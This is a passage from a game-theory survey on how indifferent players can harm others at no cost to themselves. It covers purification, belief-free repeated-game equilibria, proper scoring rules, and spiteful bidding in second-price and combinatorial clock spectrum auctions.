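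Harsanyi proved that this works in almost all finite games, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero if we draw the payoffs at random from a continuous distribution. If we add small, independent, continuously distributed random amounts to the payoffs of such a game, then for every equilibrium of the original game, the changed game has a pure-strategy equilibrium that produces nearly the same behaviour. In that equilibrium, almost every type strictly prefers the action it takes.

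Purification therefore replaces the tie with a strict preference, but that preference can be very weak. When ε is 0.01, a firm that always violated, whatever its x, would lose about 0.008 on average, and no type would lose more than about 0.018. The inspector would lose about 4.5, almost as much as before. If the firm would not bother to avoid a loss of 0.008, purification protects the inspector no better than exact indifference did.

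*Alternative Concepts* shows how much can depend on such small amounts. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching, where ε is any small positive number. In one of the paper's games, the only exact equilibrium gives each player 100. But if player 1 disregards a gain of ε, the players can stay at another combination of strategies that gives each of them only 1.

Harsanyi's theorem also has exceptions, including some of the simplest games in which an indifferent player can harm the others. If x and y both give player 1 exactly 2, and we add small private reasons to prefer one or the other, player 1 chooses x as often as those reasons favour it. If they favour x 30% of the time, player 1 chooses x 30% of the time, however small the reasons are. A different distribution of reasons would give a different percentage.

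Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, describe the same problem for an action that has an exact duplicate. They distinguish Harsanyi's standard, under which every sequence of payoff changes that shrink to zero must have equilibria that approach the original one, from a weaker standard, which requires this of at least one sequence. Choosing x for certain meets the weaker standard, because we can pick private payoff changes that always slightly favour x. But choosing y meets it too, so we cannot use either standard to predict which row the player will choose.

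### Repeated games that rely on indifference

Some equilibria of repeated games require players to be indifferent in every period, and these are much harder to purify. In one example, two players repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is a little below 1. We measure the payoff from the whole game as a weighted average of the payoffs in each period, so permanent cooperation is worth 2 to each player.

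Suppose neither player sees what the other did, and each gets only a private signal that is sometimes wrong. Members of a price-fixing cartel are in a similar position when they see their own sales fall but don't know whether a rival has secretly cut its price. To respond to a bad signal, a player has to estimate what signals the other has received, which depends on everything that has happened so far. This makes it very hard to check whether most strategies form an equilibrium.

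In *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ely and Välimäki (1999) used strategies that avoid the problem. They proved that if the players are patient and the signals are accurate enough, equilibria can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they could secure alone. Such results are called folk theorems.

Olszewski (2007), in *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, gives a version we can check by hand. Each signal is correct with probability p. Each player cooperates after a signal that the other cooperated, and defects with probability β after a signal that the other defected. In the first period, each player defects with probability (1 − p)β.

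Defecting gains a player 1 in the current period, whatever the other does. It also raises the chance that the other gets a bad signal by 2p − 1, and so raises the chance that the other defects in the next period by (2p − 1)β. The other's defection costs the player 2. The gain and the discounted loss cancel if

1 = 2δ(2p − 1)β.

With this β, each player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every period. None of the terms depends on past signals, so neither player needs to estimate what the other has seen.

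For example, suppose that the signals are always correct and δ is 0.9, which makes β equal to 5/9. If both players follow the strategy, they always cooperate and each get 2. If player 1 instead defects in every period, player 1 gets 3 in the first period and an average of 3 − 2 × 5/9 = 17/9 in each later one. The weighted average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 17/9 = 2, the same as before. Player 2 gets 0 in the first period and an average of 5/9 in each later one, so player 2's weighted average falls from 2 to 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

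Player 1's change of strategy leaves player 1's payoff unchanged and lowers player 2's from 2 to 0.5. Player 2 could have guaranteed a payoff of 1 by always defecting. When signals are correct 95% of the time, player 1 gets about 1.94 with either strategy, and player 2's payoff falls from 1.94 to 0.53.

A milder form of harm leads to another equilibrium. Suppose that player 1 defects with probability 4/9 in the first period and after a signal of cooperation, and with probability 1 after a signal of defection. The two probabilities still differ by 5/9, so player 2 is still indifferent in every period. Player 1's payoff remains 2, because player 2's strategy has not changed. But player 2 now gets only 10/9, or about 1.11, because player 1 defects much more often.

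Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004) studied the general class in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*. An equilibrium is belief-free if each player's strategy for the rest of the game is always optimal, whatever private signals the other player has received. In each period, every player has a set of actions that are optimal regardless of the past. In Olszewski's example, this set contains both cooperation and defection. Ely and colleagues prove that any strategy that uses only actions from these sets is a best response.

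They also show that combining player 1's strategy from one belief-free equilibrium with player 2's from another gives another equilibrium, provided that the two equilibria have the same sets of optimal actions in each period. While both players stay within these sets, each player's payoff depends only on the other's strategy. This is much like Nash's first table, where each player's choice affects only the other's payoff.

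Ely and colleagues found that belief-free equilibria can support many payoffs in games with private signals. But in most games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma, these equilibria are not flexible enough for a folk theorem, even when the signals are almost perfect.

### The limits of purification

In these equilibria, a player who sees a bad signal punishes with exactly the probability the equilibrium requires, despite having no reason to do so. Small private reasons explained the mixing in the inspection game, but private reasons unrelated to the past cannot explain it here, because players must now behave differently after different signals even though the signals do not affect their current payoffs.

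In a 2013 paper, Bhaskar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using the example of a chain store that faces a new potential rival each period. The rival enters or stays out, and if it enters, the store either fights or accommodates it. Each rival sees only what happened in the previous period.

In the paper's equilibria, the store fights with probability 1/2, which makes each rival indifferent about entering. Rivals are more likely to enter if the store has just accommodated someone, which makes the store indifferent about fighting. Suppose that, compared with accommodating, the store earns c less by fighting and 1 more in a period without entry. The probability of entry must then be c/[δ(1 + c)] higher after accommodation. If c is 1 and δ is 0.8, the difference is 0.625. The rivals therefore deter the store from accommodating, although they learn nothing from its past behaviour about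 how it will treat them.

Adding private reasons to both sides' payoffs, however small, removes the deterrence completely. The next rival will see only what the store does now, so what happened before this period does not affect the store's prospects. With a private reason added, the store almost always has a single best action, so it must choose the same action whether or not it fought last time. The current rival, knowing this, expects the same treatment in either case. It also almost always has a single best action, so it too must ignore whether the store fought. Since fighting no longer deters anyone, the store accommodates and every rival enters.

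Bhaskar and colleagues study games in which only one player moves at a time, and every player except possibly one has a limited life and cannot see far into the past. They prove that only Markov equilibria of these games can be purified, even under the weaker standard. In a Markov equilibrium, players respond to past events only if those events still affect payoffs. When players have small private reasons to prefer one action over another, a player has an incentive to respond to any other past event only if some later player will respond to it too. The same applies to the later player, so the chain would have to continue forever, which limited memory prevents.

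The paper rejects strictness as an alternative because it would exclude every mixed equilibrium, including Markov equilibria that purification allows. For example, some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which players take turns to move have a cooperative Markov equilibrium, but it requires that after cooperation breaks down, players return to it at random.

The result is less clear-cut when players move simultaneously. *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2008) studied Ely and Välimäki's strategies, in which players remember only the previous period. It assumed that players observe each other's actions perfectly and that each player receives a new, independent private reason in every period. For almost all distributions of these reasons, the changed game has no equilibria with one-period memory that approach the original equilibrium.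 If players can remember the whole past, however, equilibria of the changed game can approach any equilibrium in which both players always give positive probability to both actions. The 2013 paper called it an open question whether a longer but finite memory would be enough.

Rewards and punishments do not always need indifference. In another version of the chain store game, the store and the rival choose at the same time, and the next rival sees both choices. Suppose the rival stays out and the store chooses to fight as long as both did so in the previous period. After any departure, rivals enter and the store accommodates from then on. If the store would save z by choosing to accommodate while the rival stays out, it strictly prefers to fight as long as (1 − δ)z is less than δ. The players strictly prefer their other equilibrium choices too, so small private reasons to choose differently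 do not upset the equilibrium, and no player can harm another without lowering their own payoff.

Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, raises a different objection, that harming others without affecting one's own payoff can become advantageous as more people do it. Suppose that a large population uses Olszewski's strategy, with accurate signals and δ = 0.9, and a few people start to defect in every period. Against someone who uses the original strategy, everyone gets 2. Against a constant defector, another constant defector gets 1, but someone who uses the original strategy gets 0.5. If constant defectors make up a fraction m of the population, their average payoff is higher by 0.5m. The first defector therefore gains nothing by switching, but defection should spread once some people defect.

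Heller proves that no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable unless the players play an equilibrium of the one-period game in every period. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means always defecting. An experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama, which Heller cites, also counts against these equilibria as a description of behaviour. Under the formula for β, punishment should be milder when signals are more accurate, but the participants retaliated more severely.

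Belief-free equilibria do have an advantage when the signals are uncertain. Heller reports a result by Sugaya and Takahashi that, apart from exceptional cases, only these equilibria survive small changes in how players observe one another. Heller suggests that the two results together leave defection as the only outcome of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma robust both to such changes and to a few people behaving differently.

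## Private information: when uncertainty removes ties and when it leaves them

Purification breaks ties by giving each player small private reasons to prefer one action. Private information is often about something larger, such as what an object is worth to a bidder or what an expert knows, and it doesn't always break ties. To see when it does, suppose a player is choosing between actions a and b, and let D be the payoff from a minus the payoff from b. D can depend on the other players' types, which the player doesn't know, so in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium the player chooses based on the expected value of D.

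If D is zero for all of the others' types, its expected value is zero under any beliefs, so uncertainty cannot break the tie. This is the case for an adviser paid a flat fee. If D is never negative and is positive for some of the others' types, a is strictly better whenever the player gives those types positive probability. This often happens in auctions. If D is positive for some types and negative for others, the player is indifferent only when the expected gains and losses cancel exactly, as they do for the firm deciding whether to violate the rule in the inspection game.

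### Optimal before or after learning one's type

We can check that a strategy is optimal before the player learns their type, or check it separately for each type, as Feldman, Fu and colleagues (2012) do in *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient*. The two checks give different results only for types with probability zero, but when types come from a continuous distribution, each individual type has probability zero.

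Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Bidder 2 always bids their value. Bidder 1 does too, except when their value is exactly 0.5, in which case they bid 1. This exception doesn't change the payoff bidder 1 expects before learning their value, so it passes the first check. But once bidder 1 learns that their value is 0.5, they expect 0.125 from bidding 0.5 and 0 from bidding 1, so the exception fails the type-by-type check. *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (2026) proves that bidders in a second-price auction are truthful "almost surely", which allows exceptions of this sort.

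The exception doesn't lower bidder 2's expected payoff either. If all types between 0.495 and 0.505 bid 1, bidder 2's expected payoff would fall, but so would bidder 1's (by about 0.00125), and both checks would exclude that strategy.

The choice between checking expected payoffs before types are known and checking type by type matters more when the players' types are linked. Suppose both players see the same random number between 0 and 1, and when it is exactly 0.5, player 1 takes an action that lowers player 1's payoff by 1 and player 2's by 1,000. A player 2 who sees 0.5 is certain to lose 1,000, although neither player's expected payoff before seeing the number changes. The type-by-type check rules out this action because it lowers player 1's payoff. If the action left player 1's payoff unchanged, the check would allow it at every number, including 0.5.

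### An adviser on a flat fee

The organiser of an outdoor concert earns 6 from going ahead if the weather is dry, loses 10 if it rains, and gets nothing from cancelling. Rain and dry weather are equally likely, so without advice the organiser would expect ½ × 6 + ½ × (−10) = −2 from going ahead and would cancel. A forecaster knows what the weather will be and gets the same fee whatever they report and whatever happens.

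In one equilibrium the forecaster reports honestly and the organiser follows the advice, which gives the organiser an expected payoff of 3. The forecaster could reverse every report without lowering their own payoff. The organiser would then go ahead only when it rained, and the organiser's expected payoff would fall to −5.

In another equilibrium the forecaster says "dry" every day and the organiser always cancels, whatever the forecast. The organiser has no reason to listen to a report that never varies, and because the organiser ignores it, the forecaster has no reason to make it informative. Now suppose the forecaster always reports dry weather correctly but also says "dry" on a fraction m of rainy days. The organiser expects 3 − 5m from following the forecasts and will do so as long as m is at most 0.6. Every value of m from 0 to 0.6 therefore gives an equilibrium, so the organiser's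 payoff can be anything from 3 down to 0.

Honest reporting works only if the organiser trusts the forecaster, who could then lie and harm the organiser without losing anything. In the equilibrium with useless reports, a lie does no harm because the organiser cancels whatever the forecaster says. Discarding every equilibrium that allows such harm would still leave the organiser worse off, as in the game with payoffs (2, 1) and (2, 0).

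The forecaster's fee is the same in every case, so more uncertainty would not remove the tie between the two reports. They tie whether the chance of rain is 50% or 1%, and whether or not the forecaster knows what the organiser stands to lose.

### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability they reported and what then happened. It is strictly proper if reporting one's true belief gives a higher expected payment than any other report. A standard example is the quadratic score. Let x be 1 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, and let q be the reported probability of a dry day. The forecaster gets 1 − (x − q)². If the forecaster's true belief is p, the expected payment is

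1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p. A forecaster who believes that the probability is 0.7 expects 0.79 from reporting 0.7 and 0.78 from reporting 0.6. The false report lowers the expected payoff by 0.01, so the forecaster is no longer indifferent between the two.

Some payments that reward accuracy are not proper. Suppose the forecaster gets 1 minus the distance between the outcome x and the report q. With a belief of 0.7, the expected payment is 0.3 + 0.4q, so the forecaster does best by reporting 1. With a belief of 0.5, every report gives an expected payment of 0.5, so the forecaster is again indifferent among all reports.

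Even under the quadratic score, a false report can harm the organiser far more than the forecaster. The organiser should go ahead if the probability of dry weather is above 0.625. At a probability of 0.7, the concert has an expected value of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2. If the forecaster reports 0.6 instead, the organiser cancels and loses that 1.2, which is 120 times the forecaster's expected loss of 0.01. Multiplying the score by 100 would raise the forecaster's expected loss to 1.

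The payment also depends on an outcome that someone can observe. Whether the organiser cancels doesn't affect whether it rains, so the forecaster gets a score either way. A geologist who advises a farmer not to drill a well may never get a score, because nobody finds out whether there was water.

### The second-price auction

In the earlier example with known values of 10 and 6, the loser can take away almost all of the winner's gain of 4 at no cost by bidding just under 10.

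Now suppose that the bidder with a value of 6 doesn't know the rival's value. If the rival bids 8, a bidder who bids 9 wins the object at a price of 8 and loses 2. Bidding 9 is never better than bidding 6 and is sometimes worse, so it is weakly dominated. Its expected payoff is lower whenever the rival might bid between 6 and 9.

Uncertainty about a rival's value leaves the tie in place if that value can't fall between the bidder's own value and their bid. Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction values the item at 6 and the rival bids truthfully. If the rival's value is either 2 or 10, the bidder gets the same payoff from bidding 9 as from bidding 6. But if there is also a 10% chance that the rival's value is 8, bidding 9 lowers the bidder's expected payoff by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, because in that case they win and pay 2 more than the item is worth to them.

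With values equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the range has no gaps. Suppose that the rival bids truthfully and a bidder with value v bids v + d. The extra d changes who wins only if the rival's value w is between v and v + d. The overbidder then wins, pays w and loses w − v. Averaging over w gives an expected cost of

d²/2.

The rival loses in two ways. If w is above v + d, which has probability 1 − v − d, the rival still wins but pays d more. If w is between v and v + d, the rival loses the object and a gain of w − v. The rival's total expected loss is

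d(1 − v − d) + d²/2.

When v is 0.5 and d is 0.1, the overbidder loses 0.005 and the rival loses 0.045. The expected payoffs are:

| | Bid of 0.5 | Bid of 0.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overbidder | 0.125 | 0.120 | −0.005 |
| Rival | 0.125 | 0.080 | −0.045 |
| Seller | 0.375 | 0.420 | +0.045 |
| Total | 0.625 | 0.620 | −0.005 |

No type below 1 is indifferent between bidding its true value and bidding higher. But the cost of overbidding by d grows with d², while most of the harm to the rival is proportional to d, so smaller overbids do more harm relative to their cost. An overbid of 0.1 harms the rival nine times as much as it costs the bidder, and an overbid of 0.01 harms the rival 99 times as much. A bidder who ignores an expected loss of 0.00005 could still reduce the rival's expected payoff by 0.00495.

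Almost all of the harm is a transfer to the seller. On average, the rival loses 0.04 by paying the seller more when still winning, and another 0.005 when the object goes to the overbidder, who values it less. The seller also gains 0.005 in those latter cases, because the overbidder pays more than the rival would have. Counting everyone's money equally, total welfare falls by only 0.005, because the object sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less. In the example with known values, raising the losing bid doesn't change who gets the object, so total welfare doesn't fall.

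### Equilibria in which losers bid nothing

A second-price auction has equilibria other than truthful bidding, even with continuous uncertainty about values. Suppose three bidders have independent values between 0 and 1. Bidder 1 always bids 1, and the others always bid 0. Bidder 1 wins for free and can't do better. The others could win only by bidding at least 1 and paying 1, which is at least what the object is worth to them, so they can't do better either.

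Bidder 1 gets the object even when another bidder values it much more. The winner's average value for the object is 0.5, compared with 0.75 when everyone bids truthfully, and the seller gets nothing. Any of the losers could bid 0.9 instead of 0 and would still lose and pay nothing, but bidder 1's expected payoff would fall from 0.5 to −0.4.

The bidders are as uncertain about one another's values as before, but they are no longer uncertain about one another's bids. A loser knows that bidder 1 will bid 1, so all bids below 1 give the loser the same payoff. In a milder version, all bidders bid truthfully when their values are above a threshold of, say, 0.4. Below it, bidder 1 bids 0.4 and the others bid 0. Nobody bids between 0 and 0.4, so a bidder 2 who values the object at 0.3 can raise a bid of 0 to 0.39 at no cost. If bidder 1's value is 0.1 and bidder 3's is also below the threshold, bidder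 1 would then win at a loss of 0.29.

Blume and Heidhues (2004), in *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction*, worked out all the Nash equilibria of this auction for three or more bidders with independent private values. They also found that any effective reserve price, meaning a minimum price that affects who buys, leaves only one equilibrium. Since truthful bidding is always an equilibrium, it must be the one that remains.

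With a reserve price of 0.1, the threshold arrangement breaks down. If bidder 1's value is 0.05, winning means paying at least 0.1, so bidder 1 no longer wants to bid 0.4 when the others stay out. A bidder 2 with a value of 0.3 can then sometimes win at a price of 0.1, so bidder 2 has a reason to bid. Once other bidders bid below 0.4, bidder 1 risks paying more than its value if it bids 0.4 when its value is lower. But a reserve price may not help when the bidders know each other's values. With values of 10 and 6 and a reserve price of 5, the loser can still bid 9.

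These equilibria also require the bidders to use different strategies. *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* explains why symmetry rules out overbidding. If everyone uses the same strategy and some range of types overbids, there is a chance that every participant's value is below some level while every bid is above it. The winner then pays more than the object is worth and would have done better by bidding truthfully.

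### Welfare bounds and the no-overbidding assumption

Economists and computer scientists often measure how bad equilibria can be with the price of anarchy, the ratio of the highest possible expected welfare to the welfare in the worst equilibrium. In a second-price auction this ratio can be infinite, even with only one object. In the standard example, which Feldman and colleagues repeat, one bidder values the object at 0 and bids h + 1, while the other values it at a large number h and bids 0. The first bidder wins and pays nothing, welfare is 0 instead of h, and neither bidder can gain by changing their bid. The losing bidder could raise their bid to h at no cost to themselves, and the winner would then have to pay h.

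To exclude such cases, researchers usually assume that bidders do not bid more than their values. *Price of Anarchy for Greedy Auctions* (2009) points out that no bound on efficiency holds without this assumption, even in a second-price auction for a single object. Feldman and colleagues studied many items sold at once, each in its own second-price auction, to bidders whose value for a bundle is never more than the sum of their values for its parts. If the bidders' values are independent, every Bayes-Nash equilibrium without overbidding achieves at least a quarter of the highest possible welfare. *On the Inefficiency of the Uniform Price Auction* (2012) derives the same bound for auctions in which all winners pay the same price per unit and each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

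The proof shows where the assumption is needed. Take a single item that a bidder values at v, and let p be the highest bid from anyone else. If the bidder drew a bid at random from the same distribution as p, that bid would win about half the time and equal p on average. The bidder can therefore get at least v/2 minus the average of p, so its equilibrium payoff must be at least that much. Feldman and colleagues extend this bound to bundles and add it up over all bidders, which shows that the bidders' total payoff is at least half of the highest possible welfare, minus the sum of the highest bids on each item.

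In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids. The sum of the highest bids is therefore the seller's revenue, and adding it to the bidders' payoffs gives total welfare. Welfare is then at least half of the maximum, with no assumption about overbidding. In a second-price auction, the highest bid can be far above what the winner pays. But if bidders don't overbid, the winning bids add up to no more than what the items are worth to the winners, which is total welfare. The bidders' total payoff is also no more than total welfare, so twice the welfare is at least half of the maximum. (This also requires a suitable deviation that doesn't overbid, and Feldman and colleagues prove that one exists.)

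Under the paper's strong version of the assumption, a bidder's bids on any set of items can total no more than the set is worth to them, so they cannot lose money whatever the others bid. This would stop the bidder with a value of 6 from bidding 9, but it would not stop a loser who would otherwise bid 0 from bidding 6. The weak version applies the limit only on average, and only to the bids a bidder expects to win with. It allows a bid of 9 from someone who values the object at 6 and is sure to lose, and the bound of one quarter still holds. An equilibrium can therefore satisfy the welfare bound even if losing bids raise the price enough to remove almost all of the winners' gains, because that money goes to the seller and still counts toward welfare.

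The true worst case under the weak assumption may be better than a quarter. Feldman and colleagues constructed an equilibrium with two bidders and six items in which welfare is 1.94 out of a possible 4, so the guarantee must be below one half. If the bidders' values are correlated, there is no fixed guarantee, and the possible loss grows with the number of bidders.

### Mechanisms with no room for spite

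Raising a losing bid is risky when a bidder is uncertain about rivals, but after the auction the loser may see that a higher bid would have been safe. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) uses a test that accounts for this. Truthful bidding is spite-free if, for every possible list of values, no bidder could change their bid to increase their own payoff, or to hurt another bidder while keeping the same payoff and helping no other bidder. The second-price auction fails because, for any list of values, a loser could have raised the winner's price by bidding just below the winner. The test covers only bidders. If it also counted the seller as a player, raising a losing bid would help someone and would no longer violate the test.

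Aradhye and colleagues prove that for a single item, only one kind of mechanism passes if bidders must also be able to avoid losses by bidding truthfully. The seller offers the item to each bidder in a fixed order, at a price set in advance, and the first to accept buys it. A bidder who refuses can't affect the price anyone else pays, and a bidder who would rather have the item at the offered price loses by refusing it. The proof that no other mechanism passes is much longer, but its central idea is that the winner's price must not depend on a loser's bid.

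The order that provides this protection treats bidders differently, and someone early in the order can buy the item even if a later bidder values it more. If we also require equal treatment, or that the winner always be the highest bidder, the only mechanism left is one that never sells the item.

For two bidders with independent values between 0 and 1, the most efficient mechanism of this kind offers the item to bidder 1 for 0.5 and, if bidder 1 refuses, gives it to bidder 2 for free. The recipient's expected value is 0.625, compared with 0.667 in a truthful second-price auction. This welfare loss of about 0.042 is more than eight times the loss from an overbid of 0.1.

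A seller who cares about revenue would set higher prices. The formula in Aradhye and colleagues gives best prices of 0.625 for the first bidder and 0.5 for the second, with an expected revenue of 0.391. That is more than the 0.333 from a plain second-price auction but less than the 0.417 from one with a reserve price of 0.5. With very many bidders, the loss nearly disappears, because the seller can charge everyone a price close to 1 and someone will almost certainly accept.

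When several items are for sale, a bidder who is indifferent between two bundles may be able to take the one that a rival wants. Aradhye and colleagues give an example in which a natural extension of their mechanism fails for this reason, and they leave the general case open.

### Combinatorial clock auctions

Governments have sold mobile phone frequencies worth billions in auctions that give bidders the means and the information to harm one another without risk to themselves. In these combinatorial clock auctions, firms bid on packages of frequency blocks. The auction begins with a clock phase. In each round, the auctioneer announces a price for each frequency band and each firm names the package it wants. The price rises in every band where firms want more blocks than are available, until demand no longer exceeds supply.

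In the supplementary round that follows, each firm can submit sealed bids on many different packages. The auctioneer then chooses the compatible set of bids with the highest total. Each winner pays the highest total the others' bids could reach without that winner, minus what the others bid for the packages they actually get. For a single item, this is the second-highest bid. A firm that wins a small package can raise another winner's price through a losing bid on a larger one.

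*Gaming in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* (Janssen and Karamychev, 2013) gives an example with three identical firms and two bands of three blocks each. A firm values one block from each band at 40, two from the first band and one from the second at 46.5, and one from the first and two from the second at 50. In the efficient allocation, each firm gets one block from each band. If one firm were absent, the other two could split all six blocks into packages worth 46.5 + 50 = 96.5. When all three take part, those two get packages worth 80 in total, so if everyone bids truthfully, each firm pays the difference of 16.5.

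The auction rules limit a firm's supplementary bids according to what it asked for in the clock phase. After a truthful clock phase, a firm can bid at most 7 more for one of the three-block packages than for its two-block package, and at most 11 more for the other. Together, two firms can offer at most 18 more for all the blocks than for their own two-block packages. A firm that bids at least 18 for its two-block package is therefore certain to win it. When all the firms do this, none of them can win a larger package, so each can bid the maximum allowed on larger packages at no risk.

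The firms can also bid on all three blocks in a single band, which none of them wants. This raises the most that two firms can add from 18 to 23. Finally, a firm that keeps asking for a larger package in the clock phase can make even higher bids later. The resulting prices are:

| What the firms do | Price each firm pays | Gain to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Make no supplementary bids | 5 | 35 |
| Bid their true values | 16.5 | 23.5 |
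| Bid the maximum on larger packages they value | 18 | 22 |
| Also bid the maximum on packages they don't want | 23 | 17 |
| Also prolong the clock phase | at least 39 | at most 1 |

The same firms get the same blocks in every row, so the higher prices only transfer money to the seller. Janssen and Karamychev assume that firms care first about their own payoff and raise rivals' costs only to break ties.

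The example also assumes that every firm knows the others' values, which the paper calls a drastic simplification. If firms see only total demand in each round of a truthful clock phase, they have to bid more to be sure of winning, and the price is between 23 and 29. A firm that bids on packages it doesn't want may also win them if a rival doesn't protect itself with a high enough bid. In the version with a prolonged clock phase, two firms could each pay 59 or more for packages they have no use for.

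An ordinary sealed-bid auction with the same pricing rule doesn't give firms this certainty. Janssen and Karamychev write in the later version of their work, *Spiteful bidding and gaming in combinatorial clock auctions* (2016), that the clock phase assures bidders that certain bids above value cannot win. The clock phase is meant to reduce uncertainty about prices and packages, but that uncertainty made overbidding costly.

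Levin and Skrzypacz analysed the resulting indifference in 2016, in a model where two bidders share a divisible good. When the clock phase ends with demand equal to supply, the rules can fix the allocation. A bidder who cares only about their own package and payment is then indifferent between all permitted supplementary bids. How bidders expect each other to break this tie affects their bids in the clock phase, so the auction has many equilibria.

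*On the clock of the combinatorial clock auction* (Janssen and Kasberger, 2019) studies bidders who always break these ties by making their rivals pay more. Each equilibrium with such bidders is also an equilibrium with ordinary bidders, since breaking a tie doesn't lower a bidder's own payoff. But truthful bidding in both phases is no longer an equilibrium. If a strong bidder reveals their strength in the clock phase, the rival will use this information to raise the strong bidder's price, so strong bidders imitate weaker ones. The paper proves that no efficient equilibrium fully reveals the bidders' types during the clock phase.

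If bidders in the clock auction are sufficiently uncertain about each other, every equilibrium is inefficient, but the sealed-bid version always has an efficient equilibrium, even with bidders who break ties by overbidding. In a single second-price auction, a costless overbid mostly moves money from the winner to the seller. In the clock auction, bidders who expect such overbids change their own behaviour, and some of the frequencies go to firms that value them less.

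### Prices in real spectrum auctions

Switzerland sold its mobile frequencies in a combinatorial clock auction in early 2012. The Swiss communications office published what each firm won and paid (OFCOM, 2012). Slides from ComCom, the commission that ran the sale, give the total amount of spectrum (*New award of mobile radio frequencies*, 2012).

| | Orange | Sunrise | Swisscom |
|---|---|---|---|
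| Total spectrum (MHz) | 160 | 160 | 255 |
| Of which below 1,000 MHz | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Price (million francs) | 154.7 | 481.7 | 359.8 |
| Price per MHz (million francs) | 0.97 | 3.01 | 1.41 |

Sunrise paid more than three times as much as Orange for the same total amount of spectrum. Part of the difference is that low frequencies are more valuable, and Sunrise (2012) said it had won far more of them than Orange. It is harder to explain why Sunrise paid 34% more than Swisscom, which won at least as much spectrum as Sunrise in every band except one, where it won 40 MHz to Sunrise's 50.

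The prices don't prove that anyone bid spitefully, however, because this pricing rule can produce very unequal prices from truthful bids. Suppose two firms bid truthfully for two identical licences. Firm A values one licence at 10 and a second at 8 more, while firm B values one at 9 and a second at 2 more. Each wins one licence. A pays 2, the value to B of a second licence, and B pays 8, the value to A of a second licence. B pays four times as much as A for an identical licence. To tell spite from honest demand in Switzerland, we would need to know the firms' losing bids and what the packages were worth to them.

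In Israel's 2020 auction of 5G frequencies, Cellcom paid 30% more than its rival Pelephone for an inferior package. Aradhye and colleagues quote the explanation given by Cellcom's chief executive: "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". Cellcom challenged the auction in court, arguing that its design allowed spiteful bidding, and lost. The accusation comes from the firm that did badly, and the prices again fit either explanation.

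The evidence from the 2013 Austrian auction is better because it concerns the bids themselves. According to Janssen and Kasberger, most of the supplementary bids were for very large packages that had little chance of winning but greatly affected what other firms paid. The Austrian regulator attributed the high revenue to overly aggressive bidding.

It is less clear that such bids leave the bidder's own payoff unchanged. A rival that pays more for its licences may find it harder to borrow and become a weaker competitor. The bidder's managers may also look better to their shareholders if other firms paid more for similar frequencies. If the firm or its managers benefit in these ways, they are not indifferent to raising a rival's price, and a tie-breaking rule would not stop them.

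## Weak dominance and trembling-hand perfection

Requiring an equilibrium to be strict rules out every tie, including the harmless ones. The standard refinements are usually more lenient. They allow ties in equilibrium, but depend on how the tied strategies would compare if the other players did something unexpected. For example, a bidder who is sure to lose gets zero from any losing bid, but would regret having bid more than the object is worth to them if the rival unexpectedly bid less. To protect the other players fully, a refinement would have to remove both equilibria in which someone has already broken a tie harmfully and exposed equilibria, in which someone still could.

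### Deleting weakly dominated strategies

Suppose three voters choose between A and B by majority. A is worth 1 to each voter and B is worth 0. If all three vote for B, no voter can change the result by switching to A, because B would still win two to one. The unanimous vote for B is therefore an equilibrium, although everyone prefers A.

A single vote changes the result only if the other two voters split. Voting for A is better in that case and gives the same payoff as voting for B in every other case, so voting for B is weakly dominated. If we delete it, only the unanimous vote for A remains. That equilibrium is not exposed, since A would still win if one voter switched to B.

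Deletion also removes the bad equilibrium in the hiring example, where the firm doesn't hire because both types of worker plan to shirk. Shirking is weakly dominated for the high-ability type. Once we delete it, the firm expects a payoff of at least 1/2 from hiring, so it hires.

*Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) describes a game in which player 1 can either end the game with payoffs of (2, 5) or let player 2 choose between (4, 1) and (0, 0). In one equilibrium, player 2 threatens to choose (0, 0), so player 1 ends the game. The threat doesn't lower player 2's payoff, because player 2 never gets to move, but it keeps player 1 from getting 4. Choosing (0, 0) is weakly dominated, and without it the outcome is (4, 1). Player 1 then gains 2 and player 2 loses 4, so removing such a threat can lower the total payoff.

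In all these examples, the deleted strategy would make its own user worse off in some situation. If no such situation exists, weak dominance cannot rule the strategy out. When player 1 chooses between x, with payoffs of (2, 1), and y, with payoffs of (2, 0), neither choice dominates the other because player 1 always gets 2. Similarly, neither an honest report nor a false one dominates for the forecaster on a flat fee, who is paid the same for both.

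An indifferent player can harm the others even in an equilibrium without dominated strategies. Truthful bids in a second-price auction are undominated, but a losing bidder who knows that the rival will bid more can raise the price the rival pays at no cost to itself.

### Perfect equilibrium

*Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (Selten, 1975) addresses games with several moves, where an equilibrium can include plans that a player would not want to carry out. Selten had already introduced subgame perfect equilibrium to exclude such plans, but it did not exclude all of them. Selten's solution, as described in *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002), assumes that players make mistakes with very small probabilities. Play then has some chance of reaching every position, so each player has a reason to plan sensibly for all of them. Game theorists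 call the result trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, or simply perfect equilibrium.

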